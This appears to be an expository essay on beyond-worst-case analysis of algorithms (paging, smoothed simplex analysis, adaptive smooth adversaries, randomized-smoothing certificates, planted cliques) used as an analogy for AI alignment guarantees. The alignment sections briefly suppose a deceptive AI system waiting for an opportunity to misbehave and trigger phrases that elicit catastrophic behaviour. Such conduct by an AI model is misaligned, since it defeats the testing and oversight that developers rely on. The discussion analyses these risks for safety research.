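# Beyond-worst-case analysis of algorithms as a model for AI alignment standards

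## Worst-case and average-case guarantees, and what lies between

Beyond-worst-case analysis is a branch of theoretical computer science that studies what can be proved about an algorithm when a guarantee covering every possible input is impossible or uninformative. Classical worst-case analysis measures an algorithm by its worst result on any input. Average-case analysis, a long-standing alternative, uses its average result on random inputs. Several standards fall between the two, with an imagined opponent controlling part of the input and chance or some restriction determining the rest.

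Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that act as their developers intend, face a similar choice. A developer would like to know that a training method never produces a dangerous system. Nobody has proved this for the methods now in use, and evidence that a method usually works is less reassuring when a single failure could be catastrophic. Algorithms researchers have worked for decades with standards between "never" and "usually not", and have proved theorems about them.

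### Cost on one instance, and two ways to sum it up

An *instance* is one particular input to an algorithm, and cost(A, z) measures how badly algorithm A does on instance z. The cost might be running time, the length of a delivery route, or 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Tim Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, starts from the problem that one algorithm rarely beats another on every instance. InsertionSort, a simple sorting method, takes time proportional to n on a list of n items that is already in order, but time proportional to n² in general. MergeSort takes time proportional to n log n on every list, so which is better depends on the lists being sorted.

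Worst-case analysis settles the matter by keeping only the largest cost:

worst case of A = max over z of cost(A, z),

normally with the maximum over instances of a given size. By that measure MergeSort wins. The great merit of a good worst-case bound is that its user needs to know nothing about the application. Whoever writes the default sorting routine of a programming language cannot foresee what people will sort with it, and with a worst-case bound does not have to.

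Average-case analysis replaces the maximum with an expectation over a probability distribution D on instances:

average case of A = E over z ∼ D of cost(A, z).

If QuickSort always splits the list around its first element, it takes about n² steps on a list already in order, but the average number of steps over random orderings grows only as n log n. In *Distributional Analysis*, Roughgarden (2020) treats the random ordering as a metaphor for inputs that are not pathological, which is a weaker claim than saying that real lists arrive in random order.

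### Paging, where the worst case misleads

A computer has a small fast memory, the cache, with room for k blocks of data called pages, and a large slow memory that holds everything else. Requests for pages arrive one at a time. If the requested page is not in the cache, a page fault occurs, and the computer must fetch the page and, if the cache is full, evict another to make room. Here A is the eviction rule, z is the sequence of requests, and cost(A, z) is the number of faults.

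Two well-known cache eviction rules are *least recently used* (LRU), which evicts the page whose last request is oldest, and *first in, first out* (FIFO), which evicts the page that has been in the cache longest. Roughgarden (2014), in *Three Motivating Examples*, gives an example with a four-page cache and the requests a, b, c, d, d, a, e, f. When e arrives, LRU evicts b, because a was just requested again, while FIFO evicts a. When f arrives, LRU evicts c and FIFO evicts b. A next request for c would then favor FIFO, and one for a would favor LRU. In practice LRU is clearly better, because real programs tend to request recently used pages again. This pattern is called locality of reference, and a program running in a loop is the clearest example.

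Worst-case analysis does not capture any of this. Suppose the cache holds k pages and there are k + 1 pages in all. For any deterministic eviction rule, an opponent who knows the rule can always request the one page missing from the full cache, so the rule faults on 100% of requests. On the same sequence, a clairvoyant rule faults on at most one request in k. Whenever it faults, at least one of the k cached pages will not come up in the next k − 1 requests, and evicting that page prevents another fault during those requests.

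Since the raw maximum is useless here, the usual repair is to divide by what a clairvoyant optimum, OPT, would have paid on the same sequence. This gives the *competitive ratio*:

competitive ratio of A = max over z of cost(A, z) / cost(OPT, z).

The argument just given shows that every deterministic paging rule has a ratio of at least k. Sleator and Tarjan (1985), in *Amortized Efficiency of List Update and Paging Rules*, proved that LRU attains k. The proof divides the request sequence into blocks, each as long as possible while containing only k distinct pages. LRU evicts a page only after k other pages have been requested since its last use, so it faults at most once per distinct page in a block, or k times per block. The requests from the second of one block through the first of the next include k pages other than the block's first page. After serving that first page, the cache has only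 k − 1 places left for them, so even a rule that knows all future requests must fault at least once. The ratio is therefore at most k.

The proof that gives LRU a competitive ratio of k also covers other rules, including a worse one. FIFO attains the same ratio, as Sleator and Tarjan noted, and so does flush-when-full, which empties the whole cache every time it needs room for one page. Roughgarden (2014), in *Online Paging and Resource Augmentation*, observes that flush-when-full never has fewer faults than LRU and has more on most inputs. The ratio also grows with the cache size k, which, taken as advice, would mean that buying a bigger cache is a waste of money. But in Neal Young's simulations, reported in *The K-Server Dual and Loose Competitiveness for Paging*, good rules usually incur within a small constant factor of the minimum number of faults.

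Sleator and Tarjan also made a milder worst-case comparison, giving the clairvoyant opponent a smaller cache with room for h pages, and showed that LRU's ratio falls to k/(k − h + 1). An LRU cache about twice the size of the opponent's therefore has at most about twice as many misses. This ratio is far more believable than k, but FIFO satisfies the same kind of bound, so the analysis still doesn't show that LRU is the better rule.

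### Averages over a distribution nobody may believe

Average-case analysis also fails to separate LRU from FIFO under the obvious D, which draws each request independently and uniformly from N pages. Whichever k pages are in the cache, the next request hits one of them with probability k/N. Once their caches are full, LRU, FIFO and random eviction therefore all fault at the rate 1 − k/N. LRU does well when recently used pages are likely to be requested again, and this D lacks that property.

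Sleator and Tarjan describe a problem where practice contradicted average-case analysis. Items are kept in a list, and reaching the i-th item takes i steps. After each access, the *move-to-front* rule puts the item at the head of the list, while the *transpose* rule swaps it with the item just ahead. If accesses are independent random draws, transpose takes fewer steps on average in the long run, apart from a few special cases where the rules tie. Yet move-to-front did much better on real data, and again the likely reason is locality. If accesses alternate between the last two items, starting with the last, transpose keeps swapping them, so every access takes as many steps as there are items in the list. Sleator and Tarjan proved that, on every sequence, move-to-front takes at most about twice as many steps as any other rule, even one given the whole sequence in advance, so worst-case analysis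 gave the better ranking for this problem.

In the lecture slides *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis*, Roughgarden accepts average-case analysis when the analyst has a detailed and stable understanding of the input distribution D and nobody needs a general-purpose solution. Otherwise, the algorithm may fit the details of D too closely, which is a problem because D might be wrong, change over time, or differ from one application to the next.

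### A model of relevant inputs

Roughgarden concludes from examples like these that going further requires a model of "relevant inputs". Pure worst-case analysis cannot express locality, and average-case analysis can express it only with a full probability distribution. His main illustration is a 2005 theorem of Albers, Favrholdt and Giel, which expresses locality without probabilities.

Let f(n) be the largest number of distinct pages that may occur in any n consecutive requests. If f(n) = n there is no restriction; if f grows slowly, the requests have strong locality. Let f⁻¹(k + 1) be the shortest window in which k + 1 distinct pages can occur, and define

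α = (k − 1) / (f⁻¹(k + 1) − 2).

For every f of a suitable shape, every deterministic rule has request sequences obeying f on which its fault rate is at least α. LRU's fault rate exceeds α by at most a term that vanishes as the sequence grows, but for some f and k, FIFO's exceeds it by more. With no restriction, α is 1, which is the earlier 100% fault rate. With f(n) equal to √n rounded up, α is 1/(k + 1), so a cache of 100 pages faults on about one request in 101. Roughgarden's chapter gives the looser figure of 1/√k for this case. Albers and Frascaria (2018) later quantified the gap in competitive ratio, showing that for some families of inputs LRU's ratio stays constant while those of FIFO and flush-when-full tend to k.

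This theorem keeps "for all" and shrinks what "all" ranges over. The other route is to combine "for all" with "on average". Side by side, the standards are:

- for all instances: max over z of cost(A, z);
- for all instances in a plausible set P: max over z in P of cost(A, z);
- on average: E over z ∼ D of cost(A, z);
- for all distributions in a class 𝒟, on average: max over D in 𝒟 of E over z ∼ D of cost(A, z).

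The last form includes both classical standards as extremes. It is the average case when 𝒟 has a single member, and the worst case when 𝒟 contains every distribution, including those that put all their weight on one instance. Smoothed analysis, which Spielman and Teng devised to explain why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice, also has this form. Each member of 𝒟 is the distribution produced by adding a little random noise to one input the adversary might choose.

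The designer fixes A before the adversary picks D, so one algorithm has to serve the whole class. An old problem about prizes illustrates the tradeoff. Prizes arrive one at a time, and a player must either take each one and stop, or lose it for good. If the player knows the distribution of each prize, the best strategy works backwards from the last prize and sets a separate threshold at every stage. Those thresholds depend on every distribution and on the order of arrival. A cruder strategy uses a single threshold, set so that at least one prize reaches it with probability one half, and takes the first prize that does.

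Samuel-Cahn proved in 1984 that the crude strategy earns, in expectation, at least half as much as a prophet who foresaw every prize. Let X be the sum, over all prizes, of the expected amount by which each exceeds t. The prophet's expected earnings are at most t + X. The player collects t with probability one half. The excess above t adds at least X/2, since for each prize there is at least an even chance that no other prize reaches t. The player's expected total is therefore at least (t + X)/2. The bound holds for all independent prizes that share this t, even if an adversary chooses their order.

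Gupta's *Online Algorithms using Samples* describes another such mixture, in which an adversary fixes the entire instance and the algorithm receives a random sample of it in advance. The task is to assign jobs to m machines as they arrive while keeping the heaviest load low. Without the sample, no algorithm can guarantee a competitive ratio that grows more slowly than log m. With it, an algorithm can keep the heaviest load within a factor of 1 + ε of the optimum if the optimal load is large enough.

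### A claim about alignment in the same form

An alignment claim is a statement that some way of building an AI system avoids some kind of bad behaviour. Roughgarden's subject is algorithms, and nothing in his chapters concerns AI alignment, so carrying his notation across is an analogy. It goes through fairly easily, though, because a cost may be just 0 or 1. Let T be a training method, including whatever oversight and testing go with it. Let w be one way things could turn out: what the training data contain, which of the many networks that fit those data the training arrives at, what situations the finished system meets. Set cost(T, w) = 1 if the system then behaves catastrophically and 0 if it does not. The claim is

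for all w in S, cost(T, w) = 0,

where S is a set of worlds or trained models. In words, training method T yields no catastrophic behaviour in any case that S contains.

If S contains every network consistent with the training data, the claim looks unattainable, since one of those networks behaves well on every input the developers checked and badly on another. Replacing "all" with "typical" looks too weak, because a small average still allows the one disaster that matters, and the inputs that trigger it may come from an attacker or from a deceptive system waiting for an opportunity. Nobody has a sample of worlds from which to estimate D, either.

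People who work on AI safety often assume the worst anyway. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris thinks there are several distinct reasons for doing so, which people tend to conflate. A reader's comment on the post adds a reason familiar from algorithms, that the worst case is often much easier to think about than any realistic one. That is a fair reason for a researcher to begin there, but it is not evidence that the worst case is likely, just as the 100% fault rate was not a forecast of how real computers would perform.

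An alignment claim of the intermediate kind must therefore limit S to some of the possible cases, leave part of w to chance, or do both. Paul Christiano's test, for instance, rejects a method if anyone can tell a plausible story in which it fails, so S contains only the cases for which someone can tell such a story. When judging any standard of this kind, it helps to ask what the adversary controls, what is random, who decides which cases are plausible, and what happens outside that set.

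The answers are reassuring for the locality theorem. The adversary chooses the whole request sequence, subject only to f, and nothing is random. The analyst chooses f but can check it against recorded request streams. Because the theorem holds for every f of the right shape, a faster-growing f still covers a stream with less locality than expected, but gives a weaker bound.

Another paging model is more sensitive to a wrong guess about its parameter. Young, *On-Line Paging against Adversarially Biased Random Inputs*, lets an adversary choose the probability distribution from which each request is drawn, as long as no page has probability above some ε. When ε is near 1/k, the best competitive ratio is of order log k. The ratio drops quickly to a constant when ε is somewhat smaller, and for deterministic rules it climbs quickly to order k, the worst-case ratio, when ε is somewhat larger. An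 analyst who guesses ε a little too low can therefore lose nearly the whole guarantee.

The third and fourth questions are the difficult ones for alignment. The people who draw up S have no recorded worlds to check it against, and a claim about S doesn't cover anything outside it. If a paging rule receives requests that nobody planned for, the computer runs slowly and the operator can change the rule, but a developer whose system turns out to lie outside S may not be able to change anything.

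## Smoothed analysis and the simplex method

The locality theorem for paging limited which inputs the adversary could choose. Smoothed analysis lets the adversary choose any input, then adds a little random noise to disrupt the worst ones. It was first applied to the simplex method, which engineers have used since the late 1940s even though its worst-case performance, taken literally, would rule it out.

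### Linear programs and a very long walk

A linear program is the problem of maximizing a linear function subject to linear inequalities. For example, a workshop might choose how many tables and chairs to make, where the function is profit and the inequalities are the limits on wood and labour. With two unknowns, each inequality rules out the plans on one side of a straight line, so the remaining plans form a polygon. Profit rises steadily in one direction, so the best plan lies at a corner. The simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947, starts at one corner, moves along an edge to a neighbouring corner with a higher profit, and repeats until no neighbour is better.

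With d unknowns the polygon becomes a polytope, a d-dimensional solid with flat sides. It can have exponentially many corners, and several edges may lead upward from each one. A *pivot rule* determines which edge to take, and each move is a pivot step. According to *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025), the number of pivot steps in practice grows roughly in proportion to the dimensions of the program.

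In 1972 Klee and Minty published a program on which the walk is exponentially long. It maximizes x_d subject to

0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, and ε·x_{j−1} ≤ x_j ≤ 1 − ε·x_{j−1} for j = 2, …, d,

where ε is any number between 0 and 1/2. The polytope is a slightly squashed cube. For d = 2 and ε = 1/4 its corners are (0, 0), (1, 1/4), (1, 3/4) and (0, 1), so a walker who takes the long way round climbs through heights 0, 1/4, 3/4 and 1 and visits all four. In three dimensions the bottom face has x₃ = x₂/4 and the top face has x₃ = 1 − x₂/4. Taking the four bottom corners in the same order gives heights 0, 1/16, 3/16 and 1/4. The walker then steps up to the top face and goes back through the four in reverse, at heights 3/4, 13/16, 15/16 and 1.

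Each extra dimension doubles the walk in this way, and every step goes up. Bland's rule, which picks the lowest-numbered variable that would improve the objective, follows this path through all 2^d corners. A cube with 50 unknowns has only 100 inequalities, but the walk takes about 10¹⁵ steps, which would take 36 years at a million steps per second. Researchers have since found similar constructions for almost every major pivot rule.

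Average-case analysis gives a much better result. Borgwardt, Smale and others proved around 1980 that the simplex method takes polynomial time on average over various distributions of random linear programs. But real programs have structure that random ones lack. Spielman and Teng quote Alan Edelman's warning against linking a random matrix with the intuitive notion of a "typical" one.

### The worst input after a little noise

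For an algorithm A and a noise level σ, Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, define the smoothed cost as

max over z of E over g of cost(A, z + σ‖z‖g),

where g is a vector of independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ‖z‖ measures the size of the input. The adversary knows the algorithm and σ, but must commit to z before chance supplies g. As σ shrinks to 0 this becomes the worst case, and when σ is so large that the noise swamps z it becomes an average case. Their later overview, also called *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, explains the name: if one plots running time against input and blurs the plot with a small Gaussian, the smoothed cost is the highest peak that remains.

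An algorithm has polynomial smoothed complexity if this running time grows at most polynomially in the input size and in 1/σ. Polynomial growth in log(1/σ) would be better, but Spielman and Teng think this is too much to expect, because such an algorithm for linear programming could be made fast in the worst case by using exponentially small noise.

The Klee-Minty cube shows why the size of the noise matters. With ε = 1/4 and 50 unknowns, x₁ influences x₅₀ only through a chain of 49 multiplications by 1/4, so its effect is about 3 × 10⁻³⁰. No constraint links the two variables directly, so the corresponding coefficient is 0. Gaussian noise changes that 0 to a number of size about σ, and the resulting direct effect overwhelms the effect through the chain and disrupts the order of heights that the long walk depends on. Noise far below 10⁻³⁰ would leave the walk intact.

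Spielman and Teng's theorem applies to any linear program an adversary chooses. After Gaussian noise is added to every constraint coefficient and right-hand side, a particular version of the simplex method takes expected time polynomial in the number of unknowns d, the number of inequalities n, and 1/σ.

The proof relies on the *shadow-vertex* pivot rule. The rule starts from a known corner of the polytope that is optimal for some other objective t, and projects the polytope onto the plane that contains t and the true objective. This projection, or shadow, is a polygon. Each of its edges comes from an edge of the polytope, and both the starting corner and the optimal corner project onto its outline. The simplex method can therefore reach the optimum by following the outline and tracking the matching corners of the polytope. The number of pivot steps is at most the number of corners of the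 shadow.

On some programs the shadow has exponentially many corners. The exterior angles of a polygon sum to 2π, so if the shadow has very many corners, most of them must be nearly flat. Nearly flat corners arise where the constraints that meet are close to redundant, a coincidence that random noise tends to destroy. Noise makes most combinations of constraints well behaved, but the simplex method might still visit mainly the exceptions. The shadow rule avoids this problem because each corner of the shadow is optimal for a known objective, so the proof can describe the corners without following the algorithm step by step.

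### From σ⁻³⁰ to σ⁻¹ᐟ²

Spielman and Teng's bound on the size of the shadow grows as n·d³/σ⁶, but their first bound on the number of steps in the whole algorithm grows as about n⁸⁶·d⁵⁵/σ³⁰. Much of the increase comes from finding a starting corner. That search makes the projection plane depend on the noisy data, so the proof splits the noise into two parts and applies the shadow bound with only the second, much smaller part, of size about σ⁵/(d^8.5·n¹⁴). The noise size appears to the sixth power in the shadow bound, which accounts for the exponent of 30 on σ and most of the exponents on n and d.

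For 10 unknowns, 100 inequalities and σ = 0.01, the bound comes to 10²⁸⁷ steps, whereas a polytope of that size has at most about 1.7 × 10¹³ corners. For small programs, the bound was therefore weaker than the one obtained by counting corners. The theorem did establish that the expected number of steps grows polynomially, and Spielman and Teng conceded that their proofs were very loose.

Others tightened it over two decades. Deshpande and Spielman reduced the shadow bound's dependence on noise to σ⁻², though with a factor n². Vershynin replaced the powers of n with powers of log n, at the price of σ⁻⁴, and Dadush and Huiberts then combined the advantages of both. Huiberts, Lee and Zhang reached σ⁻³ᐟ² in 2023. Bach and Huiberts now have a simplex method whose expected number of pivot steps is, up to a constant factor and a term without σ,

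σ⁻¹ᐟ² · d¹¹ᐟ⁴ · (log n)⁷ᐟ⁴.

For the small program above, this comes to roughly 10⁵, ignoring the constant. That is believable but still far more than practitioners see.

Their proof quantifies the argument about flat corners. Noise ensures that most corners of the shadow stand out from their neighbours by at least some relative height s, which is proportional to σ. For any length ρ, also measured relative to the distance from the origin, the outline has room for only about (d log n)/ρ edges longer than ρ. At the end of a shorter edge, the outline drops by s within a distance of ρ, so it must turn by at least s/ρ. The turns sum to 2π, so there are at most 2πρ/s such corners. Choosing ρ to minimise the sum of the two counts gives about √(d log n / s) corners, which explains the σ⁻¹ᐟ².

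Bach and Huiberts improve on earlier work mostly by changing the algorithm, which now draws one of the two objectives at random. This random choice protects against a projection plane that is badly aligned with the polytope. Earlier proofs had to use the noise in the data to rule out bad alignment, and each use worsened the bound by a factor depending on σ.

They also proved that no pivot rule can do much better in its dependence on σ. Their construction surrounds a ball with flat constraints until the polytope is almost round, so that any path from top to bottom must cross many tiny facets of a dual figure. It takes (4/σ)^d inequalities, about 10²⁶ for d = 10 and σ = 0.01, and they state that it should not be read as a forecast of real performance. The mathematical question of how performance depends on σ is now nearly settled, but the result does not show whether Gaussian noise describes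 the programs that people solve.

### What the noise is supposed to be

Spielman and Teng argued that the result matters because real data are noisy and because, even where they are not, low smoothed complexity means that one would have to be unlucky to hit a bad input. In *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, Bach, Black and colleagues (2025) dispute both reasons, along with a third interpretation, that the noise represents rounding error in computer arithmetic.

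Their first objection is that the smoothed model excludes sparse programs. In most linear programs that arise in practice, fewer than 0.1% of the coefficients are non-zero, since each constraint involves only a few of the unknowns. The known worst cases are also sparse. Gaussian noise makes every coefficient non-zero, so the probability of getting any sparse program under the smoothed model is 0. A bound on the model's average therefore does not cover the programs it was meant to explain.

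Spielman and Teng had seen this weakness and suggested adding noise only to the non-zero entries. Bach and colleagues point out that this fix fails on the Klee-Minty cube. The long walk requires each ε to lie between 0 and 1/2, but the different occurrences of ε need not be equal. If they all start at 1/4, Bland's rule still takes exponentially many steps when the noise is a small constant that does not shrink as the dimension grows. The noise adds no direct link between distant variables such as x₁ and x₅₀, so the chain stays intact. Bach and colleagues know of no other smoothed model for sparse programs.

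Interpreting the perturbation as rounding error conflicts with software vendors' advice. The theorem's bound improves as σ grows, which seems to imply that coarser coefficients make the solver faster. Vendors tell users to supply coefficients at the highest available precision, because rounding can turn redundant constraints into badly behaved ones and slow the solver down.

On measurement error, Bach and colleagues cite PILOT4, a well-known test linear program in which one constraint has coefficients such as −15.79081 and 717.562256. These look like noisy measurements, but changing them independently at random by only 0.1% makes the original solution violate the constraint by 150% on average. The coefficients are evidently related in ways that independent noise breaks.

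I find the sparsity objection the most damaging of these because it holds wherever the noise comes from. The theorem remains true but loses most of its use as an explanation. Real programs clearly don't sit in general positions in the space of all programs, so it doesn't help to reply that the theorem shows worst cases to be isolated in that space.

Bach and colleagues put in its place what they call by-the-book analysis, in which the researcher first studies how people implement and use an algorithm, then turns those observations into assumptions, and only then looks for a theorem. They read the source code of two open-source solvers, read the manuals of two commercial ones, and talked to developers. Three habits stood out:

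- Solvers accept an answer that violates a constraint by a small tolerance, commonly about 10⁻⁶.
- Solvers deliberately add random noise of about that size to the right-hand sides of the constraints, because experience shows that this speeds them up.
- Manuals tell users to choose units so that the numbers in a solution are neither huge nor tiny.

Their theorem assumes all three and adds no noise to the coefficient matrix, so it applies to sparse programs. Up to logarithmic factors, the expected number of pivot steps grows as d³ᐟ²·√(M/η), where η is the size of the solver's noise and M is the width of the feasible region averaged over all directions. They measured M and found it below the limiting value for a unit cube in most programs from a standard benchmark collection. In an older collection, M was often larger but seldom above a million.

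This is a better explanation, but it also has gaps. The factor 1/√η alone exceeds 1,000, so the bound lies well above observed step counts. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic and the shadow-vertex rule with a random objective. The second assumption matters. If one only shifts the bounds of the Klee-Minty cube slightly, x_j still rises with x_{j−1} along the lower side and falls along the upper side, so Bland's rule takes the same long walk. The proof relies on both the noise on the right-hand sides, which solvers do add in practice, and the random objective, which is included to make the mathematics work.

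### An adversary who reacts

In the simplex results the adversary moves once. Many systems instead face a stream of inputs from someone who can watch what happens and adjust. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, study that case, using a more general idea of noise. At each step the adversary picks a probability distribution, and the only restriction is that it must be σ-smooth, meaning that for every set B of inputs

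probability of B ≤ (uniform measure of B) / σ.

The uniform measure of B is the probability that an input drawn uniformly from the whole domain lands in B. Here σ is no longer a standard deviation. At σ = 1 the adversary must draw uniformly, and as σ falls it may put more probability on inputs of its choice. On a finite domain, this caps the probability of each input in the same way that Young's paging model caps the probability of each page.

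Suppose a system fails on a set of inputs of uniform measure p = 10⁻⁹. Ten million uniform draws would produce 0.01 expected failures. An adversary with σ = 10⁻³ can raise the failure probability to as much as 10⁻⁹/10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ per input, or 10 expected failures over ten million inputs. If the adversary reaches that maximum on every input, the chance of at least one failure is above 99.99%. To get back to 0.01 expected failures, the designer would have to shrink the failure set a thousandfold, to measure 10⁻¹².

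The cap applies at each step regardless of earlier steps, so this sum holds even for an adaptive adversary. Harder problems concern many steps at once, such as bounding how often the inputs land in one of many small sets when the analyst chooses the set in hindsight. The usual proofs rely on independence, but an adaptive adversary can correlate the inputs with each other and with the algorithm's state.

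Haghtalab and colleagues get around this by comparing the adversary's inputs with a larger pool of independent uniform ones. The comparison works because one can generate the adversary's input at each step by drawing k inputs uniformly and accepting each with a probability proportional to the adversary's density there, scaled so that the average chance of acceptance is σ. The first accepted input has exactly the adversary's distribution. The chance that none of the k is accepted is (1 − σ)^k, which is at most e^(−σk). With σ = 10⁻³ and ten million steps, about 21,000 uniform draws per step give a 99% chance that every step has an accepted input. In that case, all the adversary's inputs lie inside the pool, so the adversary rarely hits a bad set if the pool rarely does.

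An example from online learning shows how much the smoothness restriction helps. A learner must guess whether each number it is shown between 0 and 1 lies above an unknown threshold. An unrestricted adversary can always present the midpoint of the interval that could still contain the threshold and declare the guess wrong. After 20 halvings, that interval is about one millionth long, and a σ-smooth adversary with σ = 10⁻³ has at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of presenting a number inside it. Haghtalab and colleagues proved in general that the learner's excess errors over T rounds, compared with the best fixed rule in hindsight, grow only as about √(T·d·log(1/σ)), plus smaller terms. Here d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of the complexity of the learner's set of rules, which equals 1 for thresholds.

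Smoothness is not always enough to improve on the worst case. In one problem, an algorithm must give each arriving vector a plus or minus sign so that the running total stays small. They show that an adaptive adversary with a small enough σ can still force the total to grow as fast as in the worst case, up to a constant. To get a better bound, they also had to assume that the vectors favour no direction. *Smoothed Analysis of Dynamic Graph Algorithms* (2025) also cites an earlier result that information spreads polynomially more slowly through a changing network when the adversary adapts.

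None of this work concerns AI alignment, and applying the p/σ bound there would require assuming that σ is larger than p. Once σ is as small as p, the bound allows a probability of 1 and is uninformative. A person who can type an exact trigger phrase into a chatbot is not drawing from a smooth distribution in any useful sense. Their σ is effectively 0, so the bound gives no assurance even if p is tiny.

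### Expected cost and rare disasters

Smoothed analysis as Spielman and Teng first defined it bounds an expectation, and an expectation says little about rare events. The general tool for turning one into the other is Markov's inequality. If a cost X is never negative, then for any a > 0

P(X ≥ a·E[X]) ≤ 1/a.

A bound on expected running time guarantees only that a run at least 1,000 times longer than expected has probability at most 1/1,000. Without further information, this guarantee can't be improved, because a running time that is 0 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and 1,000 times the mean in the remaining case meets it exactly. Spielman and Teng proposed a variant of smoothed analysis that instead bounds the time the algorithm exceeds with probability at most a chosen δ.

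A weak tail bound on running time often does little harm if the algorithm adds the noise itself, because the operator can stop any run that takes more than twice the expected time and start again with fresh noise. Each attempt fails with probability at most 1/2, so ten independent attempts all fail with probability below 1 in 1,000. Together they take at most 20 times the expected time, whereas Markov's inequality alone would require allowing a single run 1,000 times the expected time to get the same 1 in 1,000 bound.

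This trick works only if the operator can detect and survive a failure, then redraw the noise. If the noise is an assumption about the world, there is only one draw, and if the failure is a catastrophe, there may be no second attempt. When cost is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, as in the alignment claim of the previous section, the expected cost is the probability of catastrophe, so a smoothed bound would have to be tiny to be useful. A bound polynomial in 1/σ, which is a strong result for running times, would not help here.

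### Noise that the designer adds

Randomized smoothing uses Gaussian noise for a different purpose. Changes too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give the wrong label, and most proposed defences against such attacks later failed against stronger ones. Building on work by Lecuyer and others, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) showed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* how to turn any classifier f into a new one, g, with a provable guarantee of robustness. Given an image x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and runs f on the result. It repeats this many times and returns the most frequent label.

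Suppose f gives the noisy copies of x the same label with probability p > 1/2. In the two-label case, g then gives that label to every image within Euclidean distance

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

of x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 here, so a distance of 1 allows an attacker to change one pixel from black to white or 1,000 pixel values by 8 steps out of 255.

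The proof considers the worst possible f that returns the right label on a fraction p of the noisy copies of x. When an attacker shifts x by a vector δ, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. The worst f gives wrong answers where the shift raises the cloud's density by the largest factor, which is the region beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. For that f, the probability of the right label falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖ < σ·Φ⁻¹(p). The argument doesn't depend on the internal structure of f, so it applies to neural networks of any size.

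The guarantee is worst-case over all attacks within the radius, and it does not assume that the world is noisy, because the defender generates the noise. The defender does have to estimate p by sampling, which introduces a small chance of error and limits the radius. If 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.99993, which makes R about 3.8σ.

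The price is accuracy, since f must recognise images through the noise. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues reported these approximate results for the best noise level at each radius:

| Noise σ | Correct with no attack | Radius | Correct and certified at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
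| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

Those figures date from 2019, but Cohen and colleagues also proved a limit that still holds. If p is all one knows about f, no analysis can certify any image outside the ball of radius R, because some f with the same p fails there. Larger guarantees therefore require a classifier that is more accurate under noise, a different shape of noise, or more information about f. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work on the first two, including noise that varies by direction, and a series of negative results about the method.

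The same limit means that the Gaussian noise determines which attacks the certificate covers. The plausible set is a ball in pixel space because the proof yields a ball, not because anyone studied what attackers do. Shifting a detailed picture sideways by a few pixels can move it far outside the ball, though it looks the same to a person. Inside the ball, the certificate guarantees only that the label will not change, so a classifier that is confidently wrong about x also gets a certificate.

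## Semi-random models: hidden cliques and constraint formulas

In smoothed analysis, an adversary writes the whole instance and random noise then perturbs it. In a semi-random model, some parts of the instance are random, and an adversary produces or edits the others. The best-studied example is a graph problem.

### A clique hidden in a random graph

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that connect some pairs of them. A clique is a set of vertices in which every pair is connected by an edge. Suppose a graph has n = 10,000 vertices and a fair coin toss decides whether each pair gets an edge. The largest clique that arises by chance has about 2 log₂ n vertices, or roughly 26. This formula drops smaller terms, and a direct count of expected cliques gives about 21. Fast algorithms find cliques of only about log₂ n vertices in such a graph, according to *Exact recovery of planted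 cliques in semi-random graphs* (2020).

The planted clique problem starts by choosing k vertices of this graph at random and adding every missing edge among them. The task is to find those k vertices given only the finished graph. If k is a little above 2 log₂ n, the planted clique is almost certainly the largest, and an exhaustive search would find it but take far too long. The known polynomial-time algorithms need k of order √n, which is 100 here. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) lists several that work at that order and none that work below it. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists once k is below n^(1/2−ε) for some fixed ε > 0.

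The simplest algorithm picks the k vertices with the most neighbours. An ordinary vertex has about 5,000 neighbours, with a standard deviation of 50. A clique member is connected to all the other members instead of about half of them, so it has a surplus of about k/2. With k = 1,000 the surplus is 500, or ten standard deviations, and the algorithm finds the clique. With k = 100 the surplus is only one standard deviation, and more than 1,500 ordinary vertices have a surplus at least that large by chance. In general this method needs k of order √(n log n).

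Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov removed the logarithm in 1998 by using eigenvectors. A graph's adjacency matrix has a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 for every other pair. An eigenvector of this matrix assigns a number to each vertex, and its eigenvalue is large when the vertices with large numbers have many edges among themselves. In a random graph the top eigenvalue is about n/2 and reflects the overall density, while the others are at most about √n. A planted clique adds an eigenvalue of about k/2, which exceeds all the others except the top one once k is a large enough multiple of √n.

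Their algorithm takes the k vertices with the largest entries in the second eigenvector. With high probability, at least five-sixths of these belong to the clique. The algorithm then repeatedly discards any two that are not neighbours. Each discarded pair contains at least one vertex outside the clique, so the algorithm discards at most k/6 pairs and at least 2k/3 vertices remain. An outside vertex could remain only if it neighboured about two-thirds of the clique, but by chance it neighbours only about half. The remaining vertices are therefore all clique members, and the rest of the clique consists of the vertices that neighbour all of them.

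The proof covers k ≥ 10√n, which is 1,000 here, so at this size it guarantees no more than counting neighbours does. The advantage appears in larger graphs. Guessing a few clique members and searching only among their common neighbours lowers the constant 10, since each correct guess keeps the clique and removes about half of the other vertices. But each guess multiplies the running time by up to n, so only a fixed number of guesses keeps it polynomial, and a fixed number cannot get below order √n.

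### An adversary who only helps

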